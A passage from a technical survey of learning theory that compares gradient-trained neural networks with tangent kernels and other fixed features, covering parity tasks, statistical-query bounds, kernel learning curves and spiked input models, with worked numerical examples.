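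Neither the commenter nor the post's author had a direct experiment. The commenter found a study by Maddox and colleagues in which transfer with a tangent kernel seemed to work. The post's author read it and noted that the study had first trained the network in the ordinary way and then computed the kernel at the trained weights. Such a kernel depends on the pretraining labels, so the counting argument does not limit it.

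## Tasks on which trained networks provably beat fixed features

The counting argument proves that fixed features fail on most members of a large family of targets, but not that a trained network does better. Proving that is usually harder, because training outside the kernel regime is a non-convex problem with no formula for the result. Some papers prove that gradient descent finds a good network, while others prove only that the best network in some class would predict well, without showing that training reaches it.

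### A label that depends on a hidden count

Shi and colleagues prove an advantage over fixed features for networks trained by gradient descent. In their dictionary model, the D unknown patterns are perpendicular unit vectors, and each input is the sum of the patterns present in it, shifted and rescaled. The label depends only on how many of the k relevant patterns are present. For example, it could be +1 when more than half of them are present, or when an odd number are (a parity).

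The two labels are equally common, and every relevant pattern has the same positive correlation γ with the label. Each irrelevant pattern appears independently of everything else, with a frequency p_o of at most 1/2. The relevant patterns may depend on one another.

A label of this kind depends on a single direction of the input, the sum of the relevant patterns. A network with 3(k + 1) neurons (126 for k = 41) can represent it exactly. Every weight vector lies along that direction, and each group of three neurons forms a narrow bump at one value of the count. Finding the direction is hard because there are about 10⁷³ ways to choose 41 relevant patterns from 1,000.

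Shi and colleagues prove that, for every distribution in the family, a two-layer network trained by gradient descent gets below any chosen error ε with high probability over the starting weights. They measure error by the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is never smaller than the share of mistakes. The proof requires the number of neurons to be at least D and at least of order k¹²/ε^1.5, p_o to be at least of order k²/D, and k to grow like the square of log D.

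### The floor under fixed features

For the comparison, take any N features with values between −1 and 1, chosen before any data, and any linear predictor on them whose weight vector has length at most B. If k is odd, larger than 3 and at most D/16, some distribution in the family leaves every such predictor with a hinge loss of at least

p_o (1 − √(2N)·B/2ᵏ).

Suppose D = 1,000, k = 41, N = 10⁶ and B = 1,000. Then √(2N)·B is about 1.4 × 10⁶ and 2⁴¹ is about 2.2 × 10¹², so the fraction is 6.4 × 10⁻⁷. If irrelevant patterns appear 30 per cent of the time, a million fixed features leave a loss of at least 0.2999998. With the same B, the lower bound on the loss stays positive until N reaches about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

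The hard distribution behind this bound is a mixture. With probability p_o, each pattern appears independently with probability 1/2, and the label is the parity of the relevant patterns. Otherwise the relevant patterns are all present, with label +1, or all absent, with label −1. On the parity part, a predictor f has hinge loss at least 1 minus the average of y f(x). For f(x) = v·Ψ(x), where Ψ(x) lists the features, that average is at most B times the length of the average of yΨ(x). Parities over different sets are orthogonal, so, as in the dimension count, each feature's squared correlations with all C possible parities add up to at most 1. For a typical parity, the squared length of the average of yΨ(x) is therefore at most N/C, and the loss on the parity part is at least 1 − B√(N/C).

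With C around 10⁷³, the correction B√(N/C) is about 3 × 10⁻³¹, far smaller than in the published formula. Shi and colleagues took their bound from *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020), whose proof is longer and uses the cruder estimate C ≥ 16ᵏ.

The rest of the mixture is easy for fixed features, because the linear function 2/k × (number of relevant patterns present) − 1 equals the label exactly there. On the parity part, its output lies between −1 and 1 and is uncorrelated with the label, so its average loss is 1. The total loss is p_o, which means a plain linear model on the patterns already attains the lower bound. Its error rate is only about p_o/2, since it gets roughly half of the parity examples right by chance.

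The argument also applies to tangent features. For inputs of length one, the whole vector Φ(x) has a squared length of about 1/2 at any width, so 1/2 replaces N. If the starting output is zero, B is √(y′H⁻¹y). To bring the loss on the parity part below 1/2, the label complexity y′H⁻¹y would have to exceed C/2, which is more than 10⁷² for these numbers. Because the tangent features do not change, the lower bound holds for every weight vector of length B, however the training data select it. It holds even though the Gram matrix depends on the inputs, in which the relevant patterns tend to appear together.

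### How two gradient steps find the relevant patterns

The neurons start in pairs whose outputs cancel, as in Zhu's proof, so the initial output is zero. Every example then lies on the sloping part of the hinge loss, and the gradient for neuron i is −aᵢ times the average of yx over all inputs, counting those outside the neuron's active range as zero.

The component of this average along a relevant pattern is close to γ times the share of inputs that activate the neuron, up to scaling. Along an irrelevant pattern, it is close to zero because the label does not depend on that pattern. These approximations hold because activity is nearly independent of any single pattern and of the label. Whether the neuron is active depends on the combined effect of all D patterns, and any few of them have little effect. In the hard mixture, γ = (1 − p_o)/2, which comes entirely from the easy part because a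 parity has no correlation with any single pattern.

The first step also includes a weight penalty strong enough to cancel the starting weights exactly. Each new weight vector is then a multiple of the negative gradient, which is roughly the sum of the relevant patterns. This immediately takes even a very wide network out of the kernel regime.

The neurons' estimates of the count are not yet accurate enough to tell odd from even. With 959 irrelevant patterns, p_o = 1/2 and a random error on each component of 5 per cent of the signal, an estimate would typically be off by about 0.8. In the second step, the components along the irrelevant patterns start out much smaller, so these patterns have less influence on which inputs activate the neuron, and the errors in the new gradient shrink. Shi and colleagues add random noise to the neurons' inputs so that enough examples still activate them. The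 remaining steps hardly move the first layer and train a classifier on its outputs, which is close to a convex problem.

The simulation used D = 100, k = 5, p_o = 1/2 and 50,000 examples. A classifier trained on the neurons' outputs after one step was right about 52 per cent of the time, and one trained on their outputs after two steps was right about 100 per cent of the time. After the second step, the best-aligned weight vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the sum of the relevant patterns. A tangent kernel and a random-feature model built from the same network did much worse than the trained network.

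The network uses the average of yx, a simple linear statistic. Fixed features can use it too, which is how the linear predictor reaches a loss of p_o. The network gains more from it because, once its neurons point along the right direction, a few of them can fit the parity as a function of one variable.

### Statistical queries, and inputs without structure

Shi and colleagues test whether the structure of the inputs is necessary by removing it, so that every pattern, relevant or not, appears independently with probability 1/2. They then prove a lower bound in the statistical query model, in which an algorithm submits queries instead of receiving individual examples. For each query, it chooses a yes-or-no property of a labelled example and a tolerance τ, and receives the probability that a random example has the property, to within τ. About 1/τ² random examples are enough to answer one query.

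Suppose for simplicity that each pattern is one coordinate of the input. In the hard mixture with p_o = 1/2, an algorithm can query how often each pattern is either present with label +1 or absent with label −1. This frequency is 3/4 for a relevant pattern and 1/2 for an irrelevant one, so 1,000 queries with a tolerance of 0.1 identify all 41 relevant patterns. About 600 examples would be enough to answer all the queries within that tolerance with 99 per cent confidence.

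With uniform patterns and parity labels, the answer is 1/2 for every pattern. Because parities are orthogonal, the answer to any other query differs by more than τ from its value under random labels for at most 1/(4τ²) parities. With a tolerance of 0.001, one query can therefore rule out at most 250,000 of the 10⁷³ candidates. By the theorem, an algorithm with an error even slightly below one half needs at least C^(1/3)/2 queries, or a value of 1/τ at least that large, where C is again the number of possible relevant sets. For D = 1,000 and k = 41, this is about 10²⁴. If k grows with D, no polynomial-time algorithm of this type does noticeably better than guessing.

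This barrier limits a type of algorithm, not the information in the data. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) puts the number of examples needed to identify a parity at the order of log C, here about 243 noiseless examples. Gaussian elimination finds the parity in polynomial time by treating each example as a linear equation over 0 and 1. It needs about D examples, here 1,000, because it doesn't use the fact that only k patterns are relevant. Elimination falls outside the model because it uses individual examples exactly, and even a little label noise breaks it. For a fixed small k, the barrier is also only polynomial in D.

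Shi and colleagues apply the bound to networks on the grounds that the model includes ordinary minibatch training, but whether it does depends on batch size and gradient precision. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) proves that minibatch gradient descent stays within the model when batches are large relative to the precision of the gradients, but that with fine enough precision it can imitate any algorithm that learns from samples. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, calls the link to gradient training heuristic and notes that such imitation takes highly specialised networks. A statistical query bound also shows only that each algorithm fails on some parity. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove more directly that, for ReLU networks with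 one hidden layer, gradient descent with small perturbations fails on any fixed parity over enough coordinates.

### How far the main case reaches

The theorem of Shi and colleagues assumes that each gradient step is averaged over the entire data distribution, as if the network had infinitely many examples. It therefore compares model sizes and does not state how many training examples are needed. The training schedule is also unusual, since the first two steps erase the old weights and the step sizes depend on γ and k.

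The worked numbers satisfy the conditions for the lower bound. If the unstated constants are about 1, they do not satisfy those for the network, because p_o would have to be at least k²/D, which is 1.7, and it cannot exceed 1/2. For k = 41 and ε = 0.01, the required width k¹²/ε^1.5 is about 2 × 10²² neurons, more than the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ fixed features at which the published floor disappears. The published formulas alone therefore guarantee a smaller network only for larger k, but the directly calculated floor lasts until N is about 10⁶⁷, well above the network's width.

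The floor on the fixed-feature loss is p_o, so the provable advantage is small whenever irrelevant patterns are rare. With D = 100,000 and k = 41, p_o could be near k²/D, or about 0.017, and fixed features could reach a loss below 2 per cent. The theorem also does not cover the gap measured in the simulation, because 2⁵ is only 32, and 512 features with a weight length of 1 already bring the formula for the floor to zero.

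Shi and colleagues also changed the inputs of real tasks. They trained one network on an image dataset, used it to label an equal mixture of those images and Gaussian noise, and trained a second network on the mixture. On CIFAR-10, the second network learned the image part about as well as a network trained on images alone, but learned the noise part more slowly and less accurately. The effect was weaker on MNIST. Since one network labelled both parts, the difference must come from the inputs. The experiment did not include a kernel for comparison.

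Feature learning also works with finite, noisy data in a related model. *Random Feature Amplification* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2023) studies four clusters centred at μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ and −μ₂, where the first two share one label and the last two share the other. No linear classifier on the inputs beats chance. At the start, a typical neuron's cosine similarity with the nearest centre is only of order 1/√d, and a single large gradient step on the training sample raises it to a constant. After a fixed number of steps, the network predicts the true label of every training point, including the mislabelled ones. Its test error exceeds the noise rate by at most order 1/√n. The result requires tight clusters, and the paper does not prove that a kernel fails on them.

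### Counting examples for a network and its kernel

*Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compares how many examples trained networks and fixed features need on the task that Ji and Telgarsky used for very narrow networks. In each input, one of the first two coordinates is 1 or −1, the other is zero, and the remaining coordinates are random signs. The label is +1 if the first coordinate is nonzero and −1 if the second is.

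Four ReLU neurons can compute the label, which equals |x₁| − |x₂|. But with up to about d² examples, every weighted sum of the tangent kernel's functions at the training inputs misclassifies at least a constant share of new inputs, with probability close to 1. This holds for any relative scaling of the two layers. A network that minimises the logistic loss plus a very small penalty on the squared weights has an error of at most order √(d/n) with n examples. For d = 1,000, the kernel fails until it has something like a million examples, while the network needs some multiple of 1,000. The result also covers classification error, which the limits on squared error did not.

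The difference comes from how each method measures the size of a solution. A very weak penalty on the weights selects the network with the largest margin for the size of its weights, which favours a few neurons aligned with x₁ and x₂. The kernel spreads its weight over infinitely many random features and would need a very large norm to concentrate on the informative ones. With too few examples, it fits the labels using the noise coordinates instead.

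This theorem's result for the network applies to the global minimum of the regularised loss, which ordinary training may not find. Wei and colleagues prove separately that a noisy version of gradient descent reaches a global minimum in polynomially many steps, but only for an infinitely wide network.

Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, gives a proof for ordinary training on a closely related task. The inputs are d random signs and the label is −x₁x₂. Rotating the first two coordinates by 45 degrees and rescaling them gives the task of Wei and colleagues. Minibatch stochastic gradient descent on both layers of a ReLU network of polynomial width brings the expected logistic loss close to zero with about d examples, up to powers of log d, while the tangent kernel needs on the order of d² examples.

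In the first phase of training, the network's output is so small that the neurons do not influence one another. The useful part of many neurons' weights grows exponentially, and after a time of order log d it dominates the rest of the weights in enough neurons. In the second phase, neurons with a strong useful part also have larger output weights, so they grow even faster, and a small fraction of the neurons can come to determine most of the prediction. This feedback requires training both layers together. Because the inputs here are uniform, the result shows that a network can beat its kernel without helpful input structure when the label depends on only two coordinates.

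### A signal that moves around a noisy image

In the examples so far, the label depends on a fixed direction of the input. *Local Signal Adaptivity* (Karp, Winston and colleagues, 2021) studies a signal whose position varies. An image has k + 1 patches. One patch, in an arbitrary position, contains a fixed vector w* multiplied by the label, and the others contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = (log k)/√k per coordinate.

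Summing the inner products of w* with all patches does not work. For k = 1,000, σ is about 0.22, so the total noise has a standard deviation of 6.9 against a signal of size 1, and the sum has the wrong sign 44 per cent of the time. Thresholding each inner product before summing solves the problem, because a threshold of 0.8 sets about 99.97 per cent of the noise terms to zero and leaves 0.2 of the signal.

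Karp and colleagues prove that minibatch stochastic gradient descent finds this solution from a small random start, in a convolutional network with a single trainable filter and a trainable threshold. The filter first turns towards w*. As the filter grows, the noise passing through it raises the threshold until the network removes most of that noise. With a number of examples and steps polynomial in k, the error falls to 1 per cent or less.

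The network half is a result about gradient training, but the kernel half is narrow. It covers only the finite-width tangent kernel of this network, with a number of channels that stays bounded as k grows and a noise variance of 1/d, where d is the number of coordinates in a patch. Under these conditions, the kernel has an error of at least 10 per cent. A kernel with more channels, or the infinite-width kernel, might still succeed.

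To test the same idea more broadly, they shrank CIFAR-10 images, placed them on noisy backgrounds, and trained a wide residual network and its finite-width tangent kernel. The table gives each method's test accuracy at the strongest background noise as a percentage of its accuracy without noise.

| Task and background | Trained network | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, photographs of plants | 98.97% | 69.75% |
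| Four vehicle classes, images of animals | 97.25% | 76.37% |
| Animals or vehicles, photographs of plants | 99.79% | 92.81% |
| Animals or vehicles, Gaussian noise | 96.83% | 85.54% |

A small convolutional network and its kernels performed equally well on MNIST digits without background noise. As Gaussian noise in the background increased, both the finite-width and infinite-width kernels lost accuracy, including finite kernels up to 100 times wider than the network. The effect therefore does not seem to be limited to narrow kernels, although the proof covers only those.

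### Oscillation and depth on the circle

A gap can also arise without high input dimension. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) compares two measures of complexity for functions on a circle. The first, Fourier complexity, is high for functions that oscillate quickly. The tangent kernel's eigenvalue for a wave with frequency q shrinks like 1/q², so the squared norm needed to fit the wave grows like q². Adding layers to the kernel changes the constant but not the exponent. The second, architectural complexity, depends on the depth, width and weights of the smallest network that produces the function.

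Two ReLU neurons can compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it L times in succession gives a sawtooth with 2^(L−1) peaks, so each extra layer of two neurons doubles the number of peaks. Ganguli and Constantinescu calculate that the tangent kernel needs on the order of 4^L examples to learn this sawtooth, while the best possible method for networks of this size needs at most about L⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms. At L = 12, 4^L is about 17 million and L⁴ is about 21,000.

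Ganguli and Constantinescu get the figure of 4^L by applying to the sawtooth a lower bound for the hardest function of a given norm. The sawtooth may be easier to learn than that function, so the figure is uncertain. A kernel that favours smooth functions should still need a number of examples exponential in L, because with far fewer examples than peaks, most peaks would contain no training point.

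This advantage holds only for the best estimator in the class, and gradient training does not achieve it. In the paper's experiments, every network stopped at the error of a constant prediction once L reached 5, including networks started from the exact solution's weights. The sawtooth therefore shows a gap between what networks can represent and what kernels can learn, but it is not an example of training beating a kernel.

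Ganguli and Constantinescu measured the gap on parities of a few coordinates of uniform random signs, comparing trained two-layer networks of 512 neurons with a four-layer tangent kernel. Predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1.

| Coordinates | Relevant coordinates | Examples | Kernel test error | Network test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.07 | 0.00028 |
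| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 3 | 5,000 | 1.02 | 0.0056 |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.09 | 0.068 |

On slowly varying cosines, the kernel matched or outperformed the network. With 5,000 examples, the kernel's error was about 10⁻¹¹, compared with 10⁻⁷ for the network.

These parities have uniform inputs, the setting in which Shi and colleagues prove that statistical query algorithms fail. Their proof does not contradict the result here, because choosing 4 relevant coordinates out of 30 gives only 27,405 candidate sets, which makes the lower bound negligible. In the simulation by Shi and colleagues, choosing 5 relevant patterns out of 100 gives 75 million candidate sets, and the network did no better than chance once the patterns were uniform. Ganguli and Constantinescu cite Glasgow for the claim that gradient training learns a parity of any k coordinates from a number of examples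 polynomial in d and exponential in k. Glasgow's theorem covers only k = 2, and the general claim is hard to reconcile with the statistical query bound, in which the exponent of d grows with k.

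## The reply that kernels do respond to the input distribution

Most of the limits on fixed features assume inputs that vary equally in every direction, which real inputs rarely do. Photographs vary far more in their broad areas of light and dark than in their fine texture, and the broad areas often predict the label. A kernel can exploit this even though its features never change, because the input distribution determines which functions it learns first.

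An eigenfunction φ of a kernel k, with eigenvalue μ, satisfies

average over x′ of k(x, x′)φ(x′) = μφ(x).

The eigenvalue equation averages over the input distribution, so the same kernel can have different eigenfunctions and eigenvalues under different input distributions. The labels do not appear in the equation. For the inner product kernel k(x, x′) = x·x′ and inputs with independent, mean-zero coordinates, each coordinate is an eigenfunction whose eigenvalue is the coordinate's variance. Doubling a coordinate's standard deviation therefore quadruples its eigenvalue.

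### How much a kernel learns from n examples

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, calculated the error of kernel regression averaged over random training sets. Their result estimates typical performance, whereas the theorem of Arora and colleagues gives an upper limit. Split the target into components along the eigenfunctions, and let cᵢ² be the squared size of component i. For noiseless labels and an exact fit, the expected squared error is approximately

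[c₁²(1 − p₁)² + c₂²(1 − p₂)² + …] / (1 − γ),

where pᵢ = μᵢ/(μᵢ + s) is the share of component i that the predictor recovers on average. The number s is the same for every component, and its value is the one that makes the shares p₁ + p₂ + … add up to n. The correction γ is (p₁² + p₂² + …)/n.

The predictor recovers nearly all of a component whose eigenvalue is far above s and almost nothing of one whose eigenvalue is far below it. More examples lower s, so the predictor recovers more components. The division by 1 − γ accounts for the error added by fitting the labels exactly. The components that the predictor does not recover still affect the labels, and it fits their effect as if it were noise.

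For example, take the inner-product kernel and Gaussian inputs with 1,010 independent coordinates. The label is one of the coordinates, rescaled to have variance 1. The table gives the formula's error as a percentage of the label's variance.

| Inputs and label | 50 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| All coordinates have equal variance | 95% | 50% |
| Ten coordinates have variance 1 and the rest 0.001; the label is one of the ten | 0.07% | 0.0002% |
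| Same inputs; the label is one of the other 1,000 | 119% | 52% |

With unequal variances and 50 examples, s is about 0.024. The kernel recovers 98 per cent of each high-variance coordinate and 4 per cent of each of the others. Summed as fractions over all coordinates, these shares equal 50. The first two rows use the same kernel and the same kind of label, and differ only in the input distribution. In the third row, the distribution favours the wrong coordinates, and the kernel does worse with 50 examples than a constant prediction of zero.

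The label complexity depends on the same quantities. For large samples, y′H⁻¹y approaches c₁²/μ₁ + c₂²/μ₂ + … when that sum is finite. The sum is 1 for the second row and 1,000 for the third. The kernel bound is therefore already smaller when the inputs match the label, though it reflects this match more crudely than the learning curve does.

*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* measures this match by the share of the target's squared norm that lies in the leading eigenfunctions, ordered by eigenvalue. If one target has a larger share than another at every cut-off, its relative error is lower at every sample size. The paper compares two MNIST tasks, telling 0 from 1 and telling 8 from 9, using the tangent kernel of a two-layer network. The eigenvalues are nearly the same for both tasks, but the first has more of its target in the leading eigenfunctions,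 and the kernel learns it from fewer examples.

Label noise of variance σ² adds σ²γ/(1 − γ) to the error, and this term can grow with the sample size. In the equal-variance example, it rises from about σ² with 505 examples to about 16σ² with 950, because with 950 the kernel has only just enough freedom to fit the noise exactly. A small ridge penalty reduces this peak.

For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the formula reproduces the requirement of about dᵏ examples for a component of degree k. Bordelon and colleagues found that it matched the measured error of a three-layer tangent kernel and of a trained network on 8,000 MNIST digits. On synthetic data, it also matched the error of two-layer networks with 10,000 neurons and four-layer networks with 500 neurons per layer. The later paper found that, with 25 input coordinates and 50,000 neurons, the formula stopped matching trained networks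 at large sample sizes, where the finite width began to matter.

### Predictions from the variances of the raw data

The formula needs the kernel's eigenvalues, which Bordelon and colleagues obtained for MNIST by diagonalising the full kernel matrix. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) replaces this step with a simple rule for the eigenvalues. The rule covers all rotationally symmetric kernels, including the tangent kernels of fully connected networks.

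Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with variances v₁, v₂, … along their principal directions. The kernel's eigenfunctions are then approximately products of Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the normal distribution, with one polynomial for each direction. A product of total degree k has an eigenvalue of approximately aₖ times each direction's variance raised to the degree in that direction, where aₖ depends on the kernel and the typical input length. For example, the product of the linear polynomials in the first two directions has an eigenvalue of about a₂v₁v₂, and the cubic polynomial in the first direction has an eigenvalue of about a₃v₁³.

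If one direction has variance 0.1 and another 0.001, the quadratic function of the first has an eigenvalue 10,000 times that of the quadratic function of the second. A cubic function of the first direction has about the same eigenvalue as a linear function of the second, provided a₁ and a₃ are similar. A kernel can therefore learn a complicated function of a high-variance direction as early as a simple function of a low-variance one.

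Karkada and colleagues proved the rule for Gaussian inputs in two limiting cases, a very wide Gaussian kernel and kernels whose aₖ fall quickly with degree. They then applied it to the image datasets CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet, using the covariance matrix of the images and an estimate, from labelled examples, of how the target splits into these polynomials. The predicted learning curves closely matched the measured ones for both artificial polynomial targets and real labels.

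The rule fails when the kernel is too narrow, because aₖ then falls too slowly. It also becomes less accurate for the ReLU tangent kernel when a few directions contain most of the variance, because the inputs then differ too much in length. Its accuracy declines from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST to tabular data, as the inputs become less Gaussian.

In low dimensions, even the learning-curve formula can be wrong. *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2022) analyses a Laplace kernel, whose values fall exponentially with distance, on a task where the label is the sign of one coordinate and few inputs lie near the boundary between the classes. The formula works when the ridge penalty is above a threshold that shrinks as the sample grows, and fails below it. Without a penalty, it predicts the right rate of improvement only in the limit of infinitely many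 input dimensions. Training a wide network to a perfect fit corresponds to using no penalty, so this failure matters for the kernel account whenever the inputs are low-dimensional.

### Extra variance in the directions that matter

Ghorbani and colleagues, who had proved the dᵏ limit for uniform inputs, asked in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* why kernels nevertheless do well on some image tasks. Their spiked model has d input directions, of which d₀ are signal directions with variance r² and the rest are noise directions with variance 1. The label depends only on the signal directions. They proved that a kernel needs slightly more than d_effˡ examples to learn the part of the target with degree l, where

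d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

is the effective dimension.

The rule of Karkada and colleagues explains this formula. Rescaling the inputs to a total variance of 1 gives each signal direction a variance of about 1/(d₀ + d/r²), which is within a factor of two of 1/d_eff. A degree-l function of the signal directions then has an eigenvalue of order 1/d_effˡ. The kernel's many tiny eigenvalues sum to order one and together act like a ridge penalty, so the kernel recovers a component only once n times that component's eigenvalue is well above 1.

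The table applies the formula to 1,024 directions, of which 16 are signal directions, and ignores constants and logarithms.

| Signal variance r² | Effective dimension | Examples for degree 2 | Examples for degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1.1 billion |
| 8 | 128 | 16,000 | 2.1 million |
| 64 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 512 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |

Once r² reaches d/d₀, which is 64 here, the kernel does as well as one that receives only the 16 signal coordinates. Raising the variance further does not help, because the kernel still has to learn a general polynomial in 16 variables. If the label depends on only one of the 16 directions, the counting argument applies again with 16 in place of 1,024.

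For ordinary two-layer networks, the paper proves an upper bound on the error of the best network of a given width that does not depend on r². This shows that a good network exists, but not that training finds it. The simulations used the dimensions in the table, values of r² from 1 to 512, and a target made of terms of degree 2 to 4. The tangent kernel's test error was substantially larger than that of a trained network with 4,096 neurons, and the kernel's error rose quickly as the signal variance fell. The kernel curves for different variances nearly coincided when plotted against log n/log d_eff, as the theorem predicts.

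The trained networks also did worse when the signal variance fell, though less sharply than kernel methods, and Ghorbani and colleagues did not explain why. Karkada and colleagues found a similar dependence when they trained three-layer networks outside the kernel regime on single Hermite polynomials. The networks learned the polynomials in the order of the kernel's eigenvalues, but the training time grew like one over the square root of the eigenvalue, compared with one over the eigenvalue in the kernel regime. Making the eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore multiplies the training time by about 10 for these networks and by 100 for the kernel.

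### Taking the structure out of images

In images, the low spatial frequencies, which describe broad areas of light and dark, contain most of the variance and much of the information about the label. So images resemble the spiked model with a large r², which would explain why kernels do well on them. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the images in two opposite ways.

They first added Gaussian noise to the high frequencies of both training and test images. The noise leaves the low frequencies intact but makes the variance more equal across directions. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of clothing in ten classes, a two-layer network and its kernel counterparts had similar accuracy without noise. As the noise increased, the kernels lost accuracy rapidly, while the network lost much less. On greyscale CIFAR images of aeroplanes and cats, the network led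 the tangent kernel by 0.6 percentage points without noise and by 4.5 points when the noise was three times as large as the image.

The second experiment replaced the low frequencies with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance. This keeps the variances of the images but removes the label information from the high-variance directions. As more of the low frequencies were replaced, fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 again lost accuracy much more slowly than their tangent kernels.

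The experiments separate two conditions for a kernel's success. The first experiment weakens the concentration of variance, the second moves the label information away from it, and either change makes kernels perform worse relative to networks. The perturbed tasks are also harder for the networks, and real images do not exactly fit the spiked model, so the experiments support only its qualitative prediction. Karp and colleagues saw the same pattern when they placed images on noisy backgrounds.

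### Clusters and low-rank Jacobians

Some early analyses of networks near their starting weights assumed structured inputs, and they show that a network can benefit from this structure without learning new features. *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data* (Li and Liang, 2018) assumes that each class consists of l clusters of unit-length inputs. Clusters from different classes are at least δ apart, and no cluster is wider than δ/(8l), but clusters of the same class may lie close together. The classes need not be linearly separable. For example, the clusters can sit at the corners of a square, with opposite corners in the same class.

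Li and Liang proved that minibatch stochastic gradient descent on the hidden layer of a wide enough ReLU network reaches any chosen test error. The number of examples needed is polynomial in l, 1/δ, the number of classes, the inverse of the target error, and the logarithm of the width, and does not depend on the input dimension d. The kernel limits for uniform inputs do not contradict this result, because uniform inputs do not form a few tight clusters.

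Li and Liang show that few neurons of a wide network switch on or off during training, as in the proof by Du and colleagues. They also show that the gradient computed with the initial on/off patterns stays large until the error is small, so the network learns with essentially the tangent features it started with.

The same theorem accounts for memorisation. Any set of distinct inputs satisfies the assumption if each example counts as its own cluster, so a wide enough network can also fit random labels. The number of clusters then equals the number of examples, and the theorem no longer guarantees good predictions on new inputs.

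A second analysis, *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure* (2019), replaces clusters with a condition on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs on the training inputs with respect to the weights. At the start of training, the Jacobian's rows are the tangent features, and its squared singular values are the eigenvalues of H. The paper splits the space of possible label vectors into an "information" space, associated with the large singular values, and a "nuisance" space, associated with the small ones. Early stopping helps for the reason Jacot and colleagues gave, but it misses whatever part of the true labels lies in the nuisance space.

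For sufficiently favourable datasets, this analysis guarantees good predictions even at constant width. In the paper's experiments on deep networks, the Jacobian had a few large singular values and many small ones. Most of the label vector lay in the information space, while label noise fell in the nuisance space.

### Directions without extra variance

The spiked model has only two levels of variance, but in images and text the variances fall off gradually, roughly as a power law. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (Wortsman and Loureiro, 2025) studies Gaussian inputs whose jth direction has variance proportional to 1/j^α. For α below 1 and a kernel built from Hermite polynomials, learning a quadratic function of the first direction takes about d^(2(1−α)) examples, compared with d² when the variances are equal. Learning a quadratic function of the last direction still takes about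 d².

For d = 1,000 and α = 1/2, with a total variance of 1, the first direction has a variance of 0.016 and the last 0.0005. One over the squared variance estimates the required sample size up to constants. This estimate is about 3,800 for the first direction and 3.8 million for the last. If all directions had the same variance, 0.001, it would be 1 million for each.

Most targets lie between these extremes. *Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, 2026) extended the analysis to all polynomial kernels that depend only on the inner product of the inputs. When α is below 1 and the target depends on a single direction drawn at random, learning its degree-m part still takes about dᵐ examples on average, the same power of d as for equal variances. The gain appears only if the target concentrates strongly enough on the leading directions. These results assume that Hermite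 polynomials can replace the kernel's true eigenfunctions, a conjecture the paper supports with numerical tests.

When α exceeds 1, a few directions contain most of the variance no matter how large d is. A random direction then overlaps enough with them for the error to fall steadily, as n^−(α−1) without a ridge penalty. A target that depends only on the last direction is no easier to learn even then, and its degree-m part still needs more than dᵐ examples.

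A kernel can therefore use structure in the inputs when the directions that determine the label also have extra variance. That variance lowers the effective dimension but does not remove the exponent. In the hard mixture of Shi and colleagues, the relevant patterns often appear together, so with 41 relevant patterns and p_o = 0.3, the inputs vary about 30 times as much along the sum of those patterns as along an irrelevant one. This helps a kernel learn the linear part of the label. But the parity part is a polynomial of degree 41, and an effective dimension 30 times smaller is still far too large for a kernel to learn it.

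A kernel cannot find directions that matter for the label but have no extra variance. In the task of Wei and colleagues, where the tangent kernel needed about a million examples for 1,000 coordinates, the two informative coordinates each have variance 1/2 and the noise coordinates each have variance 1. Multiplying the two informative coordinates by 30 would raise their variance to 450 and, by the formula for the spiked model, reduce the effective dimension from about 1,000 to about 2. The kernel would then need only a tiny fraction of those examples. But this rescaling requires knowing which two coordinates to multiply, and the kernel cannot learn that from the labels.

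## Whether the advantage survives every input distribution

The proofs that ordinary trained networks beat fixed features rely on particular kinds of input. Shi and colleagues needed the relevant patterns to correlate with the label, and Glasgow used inputs made of independent random signs. Barzilai observes that earlier proofs share this limitation. The advantage may exist only on favourable data, and some fixed feature map may do as well as a network when both must succeed on every input distribution.

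A distribution-free guarantee holds for every distribution of inputs. Some guarantees in the kernel regime are of this kind, such as the two-layer theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues. Specialised networks that imitate other learning algorithms can learn parities under every distribution, and fixed features cannot do this efficiently. Until 2026 it was not known whether more ordinary networks have such an advantage.

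### Dimension complexity

The dimension complexity of a class of yes-or-no functions is the smallest number r of fixed features φ₁, …, φᵣ such that every function f in the class satisfies

f(x) = sign(w₁φ₁(x) + … + wᵣφᵣ(x))

on every input x. The weights may depend on f, but the features may not.

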